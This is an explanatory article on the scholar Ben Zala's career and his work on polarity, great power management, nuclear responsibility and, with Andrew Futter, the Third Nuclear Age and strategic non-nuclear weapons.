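# Ben Zala: career and work on great powers, nuclear weapons and military AI

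## Career from La Trobe to Monash, and the ideas his work uses

Ben Zala is an Australian scholar of international relations who studies great-power politics and the management of nuclear weapons. He is a Senior Lecturer in Politics and International Relations at Monash University in Melbourne, which he joined in 2025 from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, according to his Monash staff profile. Much of his writing is about how many great powers the world has and what duties come with that rank. He and Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester have argued that missile defences, precision missiles and other non-nuclear weapons are bringing on a "Third Nuclear Age". In 2024 he published an article on artificial intelligence (AI) and the incentive to strike first in a nuclear crisis.

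### Education and the British think tanks

Zala received a Bachelor of International Relations with honours from La Trobe University in Melbourne in May 2006. The honours were first class, according to Sustainable Security's *Editors and Associate Editors*, a staff page from one of his later employers. He also worked at La Trobe's Centre for Dialogue, where he was editorial assistant on the journal *Global Change, Peace and Security*, and for the Medical Association for Prevention of War, an Australian organisation of health professionals. His interest in nuclear weapons began early, and in an article written soon after a North Korean nuclear test he asked whether the Asia-Pacific would become the nuclear fault line that Europe had been during the Cold War.

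In Britain he joined the Energy, Environment and Development Programme at Chatham House (the Royal Institute of International Affairs), a London think tank. He was a full-time employee there when he won a scholarship to take a doctorate at the University of Birmingham. He worked part-time at another think tank, the Oxford Research Group (ORG), for the whole of the degree while also teaching in his department. He thanks colleagues at both think tanks in his doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Polarity for the Twenty-first Century* (Zala, 2013).

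ORG was a British think tank with roots in peace research. Zala managed its Sustainable Security Programme and edited the programme's website, and later became the programme's Director. The writer Chris Abbott had started the programme in 2006, and much of its analysis drew on the work of Paul Rogers, Professor of Peace Studies at the University of Bradford. Its premise was that governments should deal with the underlying drivers of insecurity, including climate change, competition over resources, the marginalisation of poorer people and militarisation. Zala was still writing for the site on 17 December 2012, when it published his post *Strategic Thinking in a Resource-constrained World* (Zala, 2012).

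He submitted the thesis in January 2013 and received the degree that July. Edward Newman and Marco Vieira supervised it. Mark Beeson and Laura Shepherd had each supervised it earlier, before moving to Australia. The thesis covers diplomatic history from 1815 to 2012 and starts from the puzzle that governments and analysts of the same period can disagree about how many great powers there are.

### Leicester, Canberra, Harvard and Melbourne

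By October 2013 Zala had left ORG and was a Lecturer in International Politics at the University of Leicester. He later moved to ANU as a Research Fellow in the Department of International Relations, part of the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs, according to his Policy Forum contributor page. The department was in the Hedley Bull Building, named after the Australian theorist whose account of the great powers Zala draws on throughout his work.

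From August 2018 to June 2019 he was a Stanton Nuclear Security Junior Faculty Fellow at Harvard University's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, in its International Security Program and its Project on Managing the Atom. There he worked on the idea of a third nuclear age, which later became the subject of a book. The Belfer Center's notice for a seminar he gave during the fellowship, *Strategic Stability and the Onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, already sets out the main claim about non-nuclear weapons and announces three scenarios for how such an age might unfold.

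Zala was an honorary fellow at Leicester from November 2020 to July 2025, which overlapped with his last years in Canberra. He has since won an Australian Defence grant at Monash for research on crisis signalling among allies, which Monash University (2025) announced in October 2025. His online profiles give conflicting affiliations. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank for which he wrote in 2017 and 2022, still lists him at ANU on its contributor page, while his biography at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists him at Monash.

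### Working with Andrew Futter

Futter is Zala's main co-author, and the two have shared a department twice. Both took doctorates at Birmingham, where Futter finished first. In his thesis acknowledgements, Zala thanks Futter for comments on the opening chapter and advice on getting through a PhD. By the autumn of 2013 both were Lecturers in International Politics at Leicester. Futter had by then published a book on American missile defence, and Zala had worked at think tanks and written his thesis on the great powers. Their joint work draws on both backgrounds.

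It began with an objection to President Barack Obama's approach to nuclear disarmament. Obama wanted the United States to rely less on nuclear weapons, and his administration hoped to make nuclear cuts acceptable at home by putting more weight on other systems. One was ballistic missile defence, a network of radars, satellites and interceptor missiles. The other was Prompt Global Strike, a plan for long-range missiles with conventional warheads that could hit a target anywhere on earth in as little as an hour. In the article *Advanced US Conventional Weapons and Nuclear Disarmament* (2013), Futter and Zala predicted that Obama's approach would leave Washington as the "sole traveler" on the road to abolition.

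In *A Sustainable Approach to Nuclear Zero*, an ORG briefing for policy-makers, Futter and Zala (2013) argued that weaker states value nuclear weapons because these offset an opponent's superiority in everything else. If the United States replaces nuclear warheads with better conventional missiles and defences, a world with fewer nuclear weapons is safer for the United States but more dangerous for its rivals, who then have every reason to keep their arsenals. Futter and Zala recommended freezing development of Prompt Global Strike and deployment of some parts of missile defence, and holding arms talks that covered both conventional and nuclear weapons.

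They accepted the objection that neither system worked very well yet, and much of the objection that budget cuts might stop both. But they argued that planners in Moscow and Beijing worry about what the United States may be able to do in the future, whatever Congress funds in a given year. The briefing supports this claim mostly with official statements and other analysts' judgements, which are weaker evidence of how foreign governments think than records of their decisions.

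Zala and Futter kept working together after Zala moved to Australia. As an honorary fellow, Zala contributed to Leicester's five-year project on the Third Nuclear Age, which the European Research Council funded, and in 2025 he and Futter published a book on the subject with four other researchers.

### Nuclear order, polarity and great power management

Nuclear order means the rules, practices, treaties and balances of force through which states manage nuclear weapons. New START, the arms reduction treaty that the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, was part of it. China's long-standing promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which no treaty requires, is also part of it, as is the ability of some states to retaliate against others. The older nuclear agreements are "dead or on life support", in the words of the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans. Evans (2026), in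 *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, counts more than 12,200 warheads among nine nuclear-armed states, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian.

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. The system is unipolar if it has one, as many people thought it did after the Soviet Union collapsed. It is bipolar if it has two, as the Cold War system is usually described, and multipolar if it has three or more. Scholars have mostly counted great powers by their material strength, measured by armies and economies. In his thesis, Zala proposes instead counting the states that hold the social status of a great power, a number on which people can reasonably disagree.

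The number matters partly because of great power management, the idea that the strongest states can, and should, jointly keep international order and avoid catastrophic war. The idea comes from the English school, a tradition in international relations that treats states as members of a society with common rules and institutions. Hedley Bull, one of the school's leading figures, described relations among the great powers as the "essential skeleton" of world politics, and Zala used that passage as the epigraph to his first chapter. The standard historical case is the Concert of Europe, the system of conferences through which the great powers of the nineteenth century tried to settle their disputes. The arrangement depends on some agreement about which states are the managers. In *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society*, Zala examines how it worked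 in that century when the membership was unclear.

### Why a vulnerable arsenal creates pressure to shoot first

The remaining terms describe how nuclear weapons affect the choices of two opponents, and a hypothetical example shows how the terms are related. Suppose states A and B each have 100 warheads, split evenly among ten bases, and each knows where the other's bases are.

A can attack those bases. Strategists use the term counterforce for attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their support systems rather than its cities. If A fires two warheads at each base and destroys nine of the ten, B has ten warheads left to retaliate with, and A has 80. If B attacks first, the positions are reversed. A's leaders therefore face ten warheads on their cities if they attack first and as many as 80 if they wait and B attacks.

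A's leaders would much prefer that nobody attacked. But suppose that in a crisis they put the chance that B is about to strike at *p*. They would face an average of 80 × *p* warheads if they waited, compared with ten if they struck first. Striking looks less dangerous once *p* is greater than 10/80, or one in eight. This is a first-strike incentive, a reason to attack before the opponent does, whether to win an advantage or to avoid losing one's own forces. The incentive also reinforces itself, because B's leaders can do the same calculation and A's leaders know it. Each side therefore has reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the other will strike, and these estimates can pass one in eight even when both governments want peace.

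Now suppose each state puts 50 of its warheads on submarines that the other cannot find, and leaves five at each base. The same attack on the bases leaves B with 55 warheads, 50 at sea and five on land. The threshold rises to 55/80, or nearly seven in ten, and even that makes striking first look better than it is, because 55 warheads would ruin a country about as thoroughly as 80. B now has a secure second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When both sides have one, neither can escape the other's retaliation, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability. In a crisis, it allows both governments to wait. The Belfer Center notice for Zala's seminar called it the "cornerstone" of stable relationships between nuclear-armed states, and his work on the Third Nuclear Age is largely about states abandoning it.

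The arithmetic leaves out a good deal. Ten nuclear explosions in ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in A's history, and in ordinary times that prospect would probably deter its leaders. They also could not be sure of destroying nine bases. The incentive to attack matters when leaders already think war is likely and are comparing two catastrophes.

A state can protect its nuclear weapons from attack by hiding them at sea or by launching them before the incoming warheads arrive. Some 2,000 American and Russian weapons are ready for such a launch, by Evans's count. Each president would have between four and eight minutes to judge whether an apparent attack was real, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war that no one intended.

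Missile defence changes the calculation again. If A had interceptors that could stop ten warheads, they would make little difference against the 80 that B could fire after striking first, but they could stop everything B had left after a successful attack on B's bases. So even if A built the system purely for protection, to B it looks like a way for A to strike first and then block the retaliation.

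China's position in 2013 was close to B's. It had built a small force for assured retaliation, with roughly 200 deliverable weapons, and its missile submarines were not yet fully operational. Futter and Zala cited the American analyst Hans Kristensen, who reasoned that Chinese planners would have to allow for conventional missiles hitting their nuclear forces without warning, before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Some analysts went further and argued that China should treat such a strike as a nuclear attack and retaliate accordingly, which would put heavy strain on its no-first-use pledge. Futter and Zala expected American missiles and defences together to make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal. It has since grown to nearly 600 weapons, on Evans's figures. The growth fits their forecast, though a rising power might also have wanted a larger arsenal for status.

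## Great powers, polarity and responsibility for nuclear weapons

Zala's theory of polarity is about how governments rank one another. A rising power that builds a larger arsenal for status, for example, wants other governments to rank it higher. Theories based on material strength alone leave this ranking out. They assume that all governments count the same number of great powers, and they use that number to predict how the international system as a whole will behave.

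### Counting great powers by status

Zala's main published statement of the theory is *Polarity analysis and collective perceptions of power* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*. He begins by noting that some scholars described a multipolar world, some discussed how long American unipolarity would last, and others saw the early stages of a bipolar order dominated by the United States and China. They disagreed even though they were looking at much the same armies and economies, which is hard to explain if everyone perceives polarity objectively.

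Zala counts great powers by status, treating a state as a great power if others regard it as one. Armies and economies are among the reasons for granting a state that rank, but they do not settle the question by themselves. Zala first set out the theory in his doctoral thesis, which combined two traditions. From neorealism, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, he kept the idea that a change in the number of great powers affects the whole system. From the English school, he took the idea that great-power rank is a social institution. He thought the concept worth keeping because politicians and analysts use it widely.

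Suppose states A and B are the strongest in the world and C has about two-thirds of their military strength. A's government believes the system is bipolar and negotiates arms limits with B alone. C's government believes it leads a third great power and takes its exclusion from the talks as an insult or a threat. Someone comparing capabilities has to decide whether C counts as a great power, and either answer will contradict what one of the governments believes. On Zala's definition, a theory of polarity also has to explain the disagreement about C's rank.

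The Cold War, the main example in Zala's 2017 article, is a hard case for him because nearly everyone describes it as bipolar throughout. In the thesis he traces the change from a "Big Four" at the end of the Second World War to a Big Three and then a Big Two. Later, a belief that the United States was declining revived talk of multipolarity, and observers began to describe a "triangle" that included China.

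He makes a similar argument about the nineteenth century, which neorealists treat as multipolar throughout. In his article on great power management in that period, Zala argues that its "golden age" came when perceptions of who was a great power were more fluid than the standard histories allow. Some contemporaries saw the order shifting towards bipolarity or even unipolarity. He concludes that people who expect today's uncertainty about who the great powers are to end great power management may well be mistaken. The history suggests that such management can survive this uncertainty, but it is less help in judging whether that would hold in a nuclear crisis, when leaders may have only minutes to decide.

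Borges and Lucena (2023), in *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, object that Zala offers no method for measuring status and does not explain how a lack of prestige would prevent a state with a strong military and a sophisticated economy from being a great power. They define polarity by military power and find that the world is still unipolar, because only the United States can project force globally. To support this definition, they point out that the United States had 35 per cent of world manufacturing in 1937, against about 14 per cent for the Soviet Union and 11 per cent for Germany, yet scholars consider that period multipolar.

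The complaint about measurement is fair, because Zala's definition leaves open how many governments must recognise a great power and whose recognition counts most. But some of Borges and Lucena's evidence helps his case because it is about perception. They test their definition against the label scholars give to the 1930s and the moment when people perceived the Cold War to be over.

### What governments mean by multipolarity

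British officials began writing about "multipolarity" in policy statements in 2018. In *Power, Polarity, and Prudence*, Blagden (2019) took up Zala's suggestion that such talk might have little to do with realist theory. He found that officials used the word for the behaviour of major states that oppose the Western-preferred order, and for a long list of other dangers. Using the word also let them avoid awkward questions about Britain's own rank.

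Blagden agrees with Zala that talk of polarity is loose, but he wants to tighten it. He keeps the realist definition, in which a pole is a state strong enough to balance even the most capable of the others, and he warns that vague language hides choices Britain has to make. Between the defence reviews of 1998 and 2015, the Royal Navy went from 35 frigates and destroyers to 19, and from 12 attack submarines to six. Britain could shape its forces for fighting insurgents because no major power could then seriously oppose the West. If that has changed, Britain needs to know what kind of order it is arming for. Blagden's definition is more useful for deciding how many submarines to buy, though Zala's can explain why British officials talk as they do.

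*National Perspectives on a Multipolar Order* (2021), which Zala edited and introduced, extends the inquiry to seven countries, examining how people in each use the idea of a multipolar order and for what purposes. They may mean that power is already spread among several centres, that it soon will be, or that it ought to be. Four chapters cover rising or re-emerging powers (China, India, Brazil and Russia), and three cover the United States and its allies Japan and Britain. Blagden wrote the British chapter.

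The national cases differ. Ian Hall presents India as seeking multipolarity, while Luis Schenoni asks whether Brazil has been pursuing a mirage. H. D. P. Envall, in *Japan and the dangers of multipolarisation* (2021), describes a narrative in Tokyo that treats the American-led order as liberal and worth preserving as the world becomes more multipolar. The Trump administration's illiberal foreign policy made that narrative hard to sustain. India thus welcomes a prospect that Japan fears, which supports Zala's view that the word "multipolarity" serves political purposes as well as describing the world. A further book, *Power in International Society*, is forthcoming from Oxford University Press, according to Monash University.

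### How nuclear rivalry among the great powers dropped out of view

Beliefs about polarity also affect nuclear policy. In *The return of nuclear great power politics*, Futter and Zala (2024) ask why Western governments and scholars stopped worrying about nuclear war between great powers for almost 30 years. The article came out online in November 2024 and in the *European Journal of International Security* in February 2025. They define "nuclear great power politics" as any dealings among great powers shaped partly by concerns about nuclear weapons. This includes arms control talks as well as arms races, so they avoid the more fashionable phrase "great power competition".

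Their explanation begins with the end of the Cold War. The United States and Russia made deep cuts to their arsenals, and with only one superpower left, a nuclear war among great powers seemed to belong to the past. Western attention moved to poorly guarded Russian weapons and to "rogue" states such as North Korea, Iraq and Iran, then to terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a one per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to build a bomb, the government had to respond as though it were certain. President Obama later named a terrorist nuclear attack on an American city as his greatest worry. Think tanks pursued the topics that attracted funding, and Futter and Zala quote the strategist Paul Bracken's remark that they "have to fish where the fish are".

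The new priorities led Washington to withdraw from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, deploy a national defence system and start the Prompt Global Strike programme, all with weak states and terrorists in mind. But Moscow and Beijing were still thinking about great-power deterrence, and they saw that these systems might one day weaken their own ability to retaliate. Russia developed weapons that could get past the defences, including the Sarmat heavy missile, the Avangard glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. Meanwhile a belief that the United States was in decline, "whether accurate or otherwise", raised Russia, China and to a lesser extent India to the rank of poles. This account applies Zala's theory of polarity to recent history by making the change of order depend on what people believed about American power.

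Futter and Zala conclude that the death of strategic arms control and the return of arms racing are largely the direct result of Western governments ignoring the concerns of other nuclear-armed powers. The timing is consistent with this, since the American programmes came before the Russian weapons. But they also describe a Russian elite that wants nuclear weapons for prestige and as proof of great-power status. That motive would have pushed Russia towards new missiles even if the United States had paid more attention to its concerns, and the article gives no way to separate the two causes.

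They trace the dispute over the South China Sea to China's missile submarines. China has a fairly small land-based arsenal and few bombers, so its ability to retaliate depends heavily on these submarines. Those that leave its northern bases have to pass through waters surrounded by American partners, where the United States and its allies can track them. The newer base on Hainan Island opens directly onto the South China Sea. If China can keep hostile forces out of part of that sea, its submarines have a protected area from which they can threaten American bases in Hawaii and Guam. On this account, the runways on remote reefs are meant to help secure China's second-strike capability.

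Futter and Zala find the usual explanations, resources and status, insufficient because China could import oil, gas and fish, and could show off its status in easier ways. They add that Beijing has been readier to compromise in the East China Sea, where less is at stake for its missile submarines. The comparison is suggestive, though China's territorial claims in the two seas differ in other ways. The argument is a change of mind for Zala, whose 2017 opinion article, *Australia and global security*, put China's status at the heart of the same dispute. He wrote that China was acting as a great power with a sphere of influence and gambling that Washington would come to treat it as a peer.

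India fits the pattern less well. It has good relations with both Washington and Moscow, and although China has more than twice as many warheads, the balance between the two looks stable. India never signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them, but it has won a good deal of acceptance by presenting itself as a "responsible" nuclear power. India matters to the argument because any arrangement among the nuclear-armed great powers will now have to include a state outside the treaty.

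Futter and Zala draw lessons from the Cold War and the nineteenth century. They conclude from the Cold War that rivals can recognise a shared danger, provided their leaders understand that their own actions may be frightening the other side. They also argue that intense rivalry among the great powers encourages other states to seek nuclear weapons, and that it was no coincidence that states signed the NPT during a thaw between the superpowers. One treaty is weak evidence for a general rule, and India held its first nuclear test in 1974, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good.

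Futter and Zala use the nineteenth century as a guide to a world with several great powers. Alliances shifted more often then, and great powers allied with one another as well as with smaller states. Such alliances make it hard to plan deterrence as a set of separate pairs of states. A quarrel involving a small ally can also draw in its patron and then the patron's rival. Yet the Concert of Europe showed that great powers with fairly weak political ties can act together to preserve the system that gives them their position. Futter and Zala think some direct collaboration of this kind, "perhaps even collusion", is probably necessary to avoid nuclear war.

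### Hedley Bull and the war in Ukraine

Less than four days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto "high combat alert". In *Washington rediscovers 'nuclear responsibility' in the Ukraine crisis*, Zala (2022) wrote that serious nuclear threats in an international crisis had been largely absent for most of the previous 40 years. That is truer of the great powers than of India and Pakistan, which fought a limited war in 1999 and came close to another in 2002.

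Zala used Hedley Bull's ideas to interpret the American response. According to the Lowy Institute's summary of the article's theme, Bull held that great powers have special obligations to avoid the worst possible catastrophe. Scholars use the term "special responsibilities" for duties that fall on great powers because of their capabilities. The reasoning is that smaller states accept the great powers' extra rights only if the great powers use their position to keep order, which a nuclear war would destroy. RealClearWorld's *Glimmers of Hope for 'Nuclear Responsibility'* (2022), which appears to be an excerpt from Zala's article, finds a "small glimmer of hope" in the Biden administration's restraint. On this reading, nuclear great power management had returned along with nuclear competition.

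Restraint of this kind is hard to distinguish from successful deterrence. Putin made the threat to keep NATO out of the war, and NATO stayed out. A president who felt a duty to avoid catastrophe might have behaved the same way as one who only feared Russian weapons. Futter and Zala later gave a bleaker account, in which Russia uses nuclear threats to make conventional aggression easier. Bull's idea of joint management also requires more than restraint by one side.

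Zala also thinks responsible great powers have to accept being vulnerable. In his 2017 opinion article, he called one more nuclear-armed state "regrettable but not catastrophic", so long as both sides accepted that neither could safely attack. He argued that the danger over North Korea was that the United States officially refused to accept that each country was vulnerable to the other. In another Lowy article that year, he wrote that relative peace was possible without American dominance if Washington was honest about the limits of its power.

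He has also approached the nuclear age through philosophy, in a December 2023 article in the *Review of International Studies* on Jean-Paul Sartre, Raymond Aron and the limits of existentialism in the nuclear age. Sartre was the best-known French existentialist, and Aron was a sociologist who wrote extensively on war and strategy. Existentialism starts with the freedom and responsibility of the individual, whereas Bull wrote about the duties of great powers.

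Zala later spoke with the scholar Megan Dee on *NukeChat Episode 2*, a podcast episode from the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank. They discussed how ideas of nuclear responsibility have changed since 1945 and how states now question or undermine them, including at the NPT's review meetings. Nuclear responsibility here covers a range of norms and practices, some of which also apply to states without nuclear weapons.

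### Who pays for great power management

When a few states manage the world's dangers, they may put their own interests first. Zala raised this problem himself in *Contemporary Great Power Relations*, an online forum that he chaired in 2017, when he asked whether an exclusive, "even collusive", role for the great powers could still be legitimate. He distinguished a minimalist role, in which the great powers manage crises among themselves to avoid war, from a maximalist one, in which they also lead on matters such as climate change. The minimalist role is less demanding, but great powers can sacrifice weaker states in performing it. Zala wondered whether Washington and Beijing might settle their differences over the South China Sea at the expense of the Southeast Asian claimants, much as neighbouring empires once partitioned Poland.

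Several participants were sceptical. Luke Glanville thought that repeated exposure of Western hypocrisy had made Russia and China unwilling to let the West have its way. Joseph Camilleri, who hosted the forum, saw little prospect of the great powers producing a stable order and credited most progress to coalitions of small and middle powers, civil society groups and international agencies. Another participant asked whether the great powers of the past had worked together or their interests had just happened to align. This is the most fundamental objection, because if aligned interests explain the peaceful periods, responsibility adds nothing to the explanation.

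Zala replied in the forum that great power management means more than strategic bargaining only if other states expect the great powers to define their interests broadly. After the major wars of the past, smaller states mainly asked the great powers to control their quarrels with each other. Smaller states now expect much more, and he suggested they might have to accept less American leadership on global problems in return for steadier relations between Washington and Beijing. He admitted that the drawbacks for smaller states "could be significant".

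The exclusion is sharpest in the nuclear case. Under the NPT the five recognised nuclear powers promised eventually to disarm, but by 2017 most of the treaty's other members had lost patience and negotiated a new treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. Supporters of the ban reject the idea that a nuclear-armed state can be responsible. Zala was sympathetic to their frustration, and he criticised Australia for boycotting the negotiations instead of attending and voicing its dissent, as the Netherlands did. He expected the ban to take effect by the end of 2017, but it entered into force only in January 2021.

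In a more practical answer, Zala and Futter argue that enough weaker states accepted the NPT because they saw the superpowers behaving responsibly, so great powers that neglect their duties risk losing the consent that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. This gives the great powers a selfish reason to take other states seriously, but it gives those states no say in what counts as responsible and no means of enforcing it other than leaving the treaty or building their own weapons.

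## The Third Nuclear Age thesis with Andrew Futter

States that distrust the great powers can also acquire non-nuclear weapons that weaken nuclear forces. Futter and Zala call these strategic non-nuclear weapons (SNNW). The term covers missile defences, precision missiles, anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations and any other non-nuclear system that can threaten nuclear forces or make their use less effective. Futter and Zala (2021) argued in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, published in the *European Journal of International Security*, that the world was about to enter an era in which SNNW would shape nuclear politics as much as nuclear weapons do. Their argument covers the safety of arsenals, arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and the prospects for disarmament.

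### How a nuclear age begins

In Futter and Zala's account, the First Nuclear Age ran from 1945 to the end of the Cold War. The main fear was that a war between the superpowers would escalate to a full nuclear exchange. Governments relied on mutual vulnerability, and later also on arms control, to prevent this.

In the Second Nuclear Age, from about 1990, attention moved to new nuclear states, "rogue" governments and terrorists. Many American strategists doubted that deterrence by punishment, the threat of retaliation, would work against such opponents. They preferred deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail. This required missile defences and weapons that could destroy missiles before launch.

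Futter and Zala write that nuclear ages "begin in the mind". Analysts and officials come to believe that the main nuclear danger has changed. Once enough of them do, governments buy different weapons and leave old agreements, and the new age becomes real. In 1993 the American strategist Brad Roberts was already recommending missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and massive, precise conventional firepower. By 2002 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review had combined nuclear and conventional, offensive and defensive forces in a "new triad". Russia and China never accepted that a Second Nuclear Age had begun, but they had to respond to the weapons it produced, partly by building their own.

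Futter and Zala describe the coming era as "First Nuclear Age politics with Second Nuclear Age technology" because great-power rivalry has returned while the newer weapons have kept spreading. They say this era is avoidable because political choices are producing it.

### Four technologies and their combined effect

Missile defence is the oldest of the four technological developments in the article. Research goes back to the 1940s, but interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it have become credible against some threats only in the last 20 years or so. By 2021, the United States, Russia, China and India had deployed defences or were doing so.

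Non-nuclear weapons have also become better at finding and hitting nuclear forces. Precision missiles, including hypersonic ones, might destroy mobile launchers, and new tracking methods might expose submarines. Anti-satellite weapons are an indirect threat, because the leading nuclear powers depend on satellites for early warning and communications.

Futter and Zala worry more about cyber operations that stop a missile launch than about the popular fear of a hacker launching one. An intruder might block the order to fire, or feed false data to the early-warning system so that it detects nothing or reports attacks that are not happening. Even suspecting such an intrusion would make leaders less sure that they could retaliate.

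The last development is digital sensing, increasingly driven by AI. It helps a military process data from its satellites and other sensors to track an opponent's forces. Futter and Zala described AI as still "in its infancy", a description that is now dated.

An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear missiles and its opponent has 20 interceptors that never miss. If the state fires everything, 80 missiles get through, so the defence is close to useless. But if the opponent first destroys 85 of the missiles with conventional weapons, the interceptors can stop the remaining 15. If a cyber attack also kept half the surviving missiles from launching, the conventional strike would need to destroy only 60. Of the 40 left, 20 would launch, and the interceptors could stop them all.

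Futter and Zala conclude that studying each weapon separately will miss most of the weapons' combined effect. Limiting a country's interceptors, for example, means little unless negotiators also consider what that country could destroy before it needs to use them.

In the same example, the attack could easily fail. If the conventional strike destroyed 70 missiles instead of 85, ten would get through even if every interceptor worked. If it destroyed 85 but each interceptor worked only half the time, about six of the remaining 15 would get through. Either result would be catastrophic for the attacker. Futter and Zala concede that a disarming strike with SNNW alone was not yet technically feasible and might remain impossible throughout the Third Nuclear Age. They also expect surprise attacks in peacetime to remain unlikely.

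Zala and Futter argue, as they had in 2013, that fear of what an opponent may be able to do later drives policy anyway. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, recalled having to choose forces to balance Soviet ones that "might exist tomorrow". A non-nuclear strike would also not break the nuclear taboo, the moral and political inhibition against using nuclear weapons. Leaders might therefore find such a strike easier to order, which might make the threat of one more believable to their opponents.

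The fear of a disarming strike is most dangerous once fighting has begun. A government that sees conventional missiles landing near its nuclear bases may mistake a limited attack for the start of a disarming one. It then has an incentive to use its nuclear weapons first, before it loses them. Futter and Zala regard this as a more immediate danger than the disarming strike itself.

### Four possible futures

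Futter and Zala judge that the most likely future is one in which SNNW drive nuclear proliferation. Each nuclear-armed state would enlarge and modernise its arsenal to be sure that some of it would survive. In the illustration, a state that doubled its force to 200 missiles would have 30 left after losing 85 per cent of them, and ten would get past the interceptors. Deterrence would survive, but with larger arsenals and at greater cost. The nearest precedent is the arms race of the 1950s and 1960s, but this one would have more competitors.

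Futter and Zala add that fewer new states might seek nuclear weapons in such a world, because a small new arsenal would be the easiest to destroy. This would work against the effect of great-power rivalry, which they argued in 2024 encourages other states to seek the bomb.

In another scenario, one state, most likely the United States, gains a temporary advantage. Futter and Zala consider this highly destabilising. Weaker states would keep their weapons on high alert and rush out countermeasures before anyone knew whether they worked. The leading state might take more risks, particularly if its leaders assumed everyone else saw their intentions as defensive. Futter and Zala cite the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, when James Forrestal, the defence secretary, thought his country could accept "certain risks otherwise unacceptable".

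Restraint is the least dangerous path. States would limit SNNW through treaties, other agreements and shared norms, much as the superpowers limited missile defence in 1972. States would have to give up possible advantages and live with the suspicion that others were cheating. Nuclear weapons would remain central to world politics. Futter and Zala doubt that restraint could be permanent. Arms control has tended to follow the deployment of new weapons, so they think periods of restraint after bouts of arms racing are more plausible.

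The fourth and least likely scenario is stability through SNNW. Non-nuclear weapons would undermine everyone's nuclear forces without putting any one state ahead, and governments would come to rely on them for deterrence. This could even lead to nuclear disarmament. Even then, conventional wars might become more common, and a state that kept a few nuclear weapons might fire them in desperation. In 2013 Futter and Zala had argued that better American conventional weapons would make disarmament harder. The two positions are consistent because this scenario depends on rough equality among rivals, while Obama's approach depended on an American lead.

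Futter and Zala propose measures meant to make restraint more likely. Governments could regulate weapons before deploying them widely, trade limits on one kind of system for limits on another, and develop norms against using the most dangerous ones. They could also give leaders more time to decide by lowering alert levels, improving early warning and setting up a hotline for all nuclear-armed states. Futter and Zala also suggest starting negotiations from the most dangerous routes to nuclear use instead of from types of weapon, because one missile can serve several purposes and an opponent may be unable to tell which is intended.

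Futter and Zala's most ambitious proposal is for the United States to freeze its own deployments. They accept that Washington will not stop to let others catch up, but think it might stop to avoid an expensive arms race. For this to happen, the major powers would have to recognise "special responsibilities" for avoiding dangerous crises, an idea Futter and Zala take from Hedley Bull. They admit that the necessary political leadership was scarce. American policy was also moving the other way, as the Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review had ruled out any limits on future defences.

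### Two objections

Dividing nuclear history into ages may be artificial. Futter and Zala agree that policies and technologies overlap from one period to the next, and that their division makes most sense from an American perspective. Some historians also doubt that mutual vulnerability restrained the superpowers as much as the usual account of the First Nuclear Age implies. Futter and Zala answer that a belief can change policy even if it is historically wrong. They add that without some such division, analysts risk treating every development since 1945 as equally important.

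This argument works well for the Second Nuclear Age, where Futter and Zala can name the strategists who held the idea and the weapons that followed. It works less well for the Third. They say an age begins with a new way of thinking, but the weapons behind the Third Nuclear Age came from the thinking of the Second. A widespread fear of non-nuclear attack would be new, but in 2021 they were mostly predicting it.

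A more technical objection is that secure arsenals are harder to threaten than the thesis implies. States can move missiles, hide submarines and build decoys, and an attacker has to find nearly everything at once. Futter and Zala acknowledge that countermeasures exist, and cite an exchange in the journal *International Security* in which Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's claim that technology has opened a "new era of counterforce". They again answer that governments act on what might become possible. They also expect states with small arsenals, such as North Korea, to feel the effects first.

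The objection weakens the most likely scenario less than the others. A state that keeps its arsenal secure by building more missiles has still changed its nuclear policy because of SNNW, as expected in that scenario. Akiyama (2026), in *Imagining a Future Arms Control and Disarmament Regime in Asia*, describes China building new silo fields and investing in mobile and sea-based missiles that are more likely to survive an attack. This fits the thesis, though China would have reason to build the same forces if it feared only American nuclear weapons. Countermeasures do more to weaken the argument about crises, because a secure arsenal removes much of the pressure to fire first.

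### From a claim about weapons to a study of twenty countries

The thesis had changed several times before 2021 and has changed again since. In the book chapter *Emerging Non-Nuclear Technology and the Future of the Global Nuclear Order*, Futter and Zala (2019) described three pathways, only one of which might lead towards a world without nuclear weapons. In a seminar at the Belfer Center, Zala set out three scenarios and attributed the new age to the spread of SNNW and the abandonment of mutual vulnerability. The 2021 article has four scenarios and focuses more on how ideas about nuclear danger become policy.

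Futter's European Research Council project, worth about £1.5 million, ran at Leicester from August 2020 to July 2025. It began with SNNW and later expanded to include geopolitics and norms, according to its website. The main result of the wider approach is *The Global Third Nuclear Age* (2025), which Futter and Zala wrote with Ludovica Castelli, Cameron Hunter, Olamide Samuel and Francesca Silvestri. The book is the only publication that SIPRI's short biography of Zala mentions.

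The book covers 20 countries and draws on dozens of interviews and on non-English sources, which partly addresses the complaint about an American point of view. It sorts the countries into four groups with different ideas of how to be secure.

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Nuclear traditionalists | United States, France, Russia, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Technological transformers | Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan |
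| Hedgers and balancers | Iran, Germany, India, United Kingdom, China |
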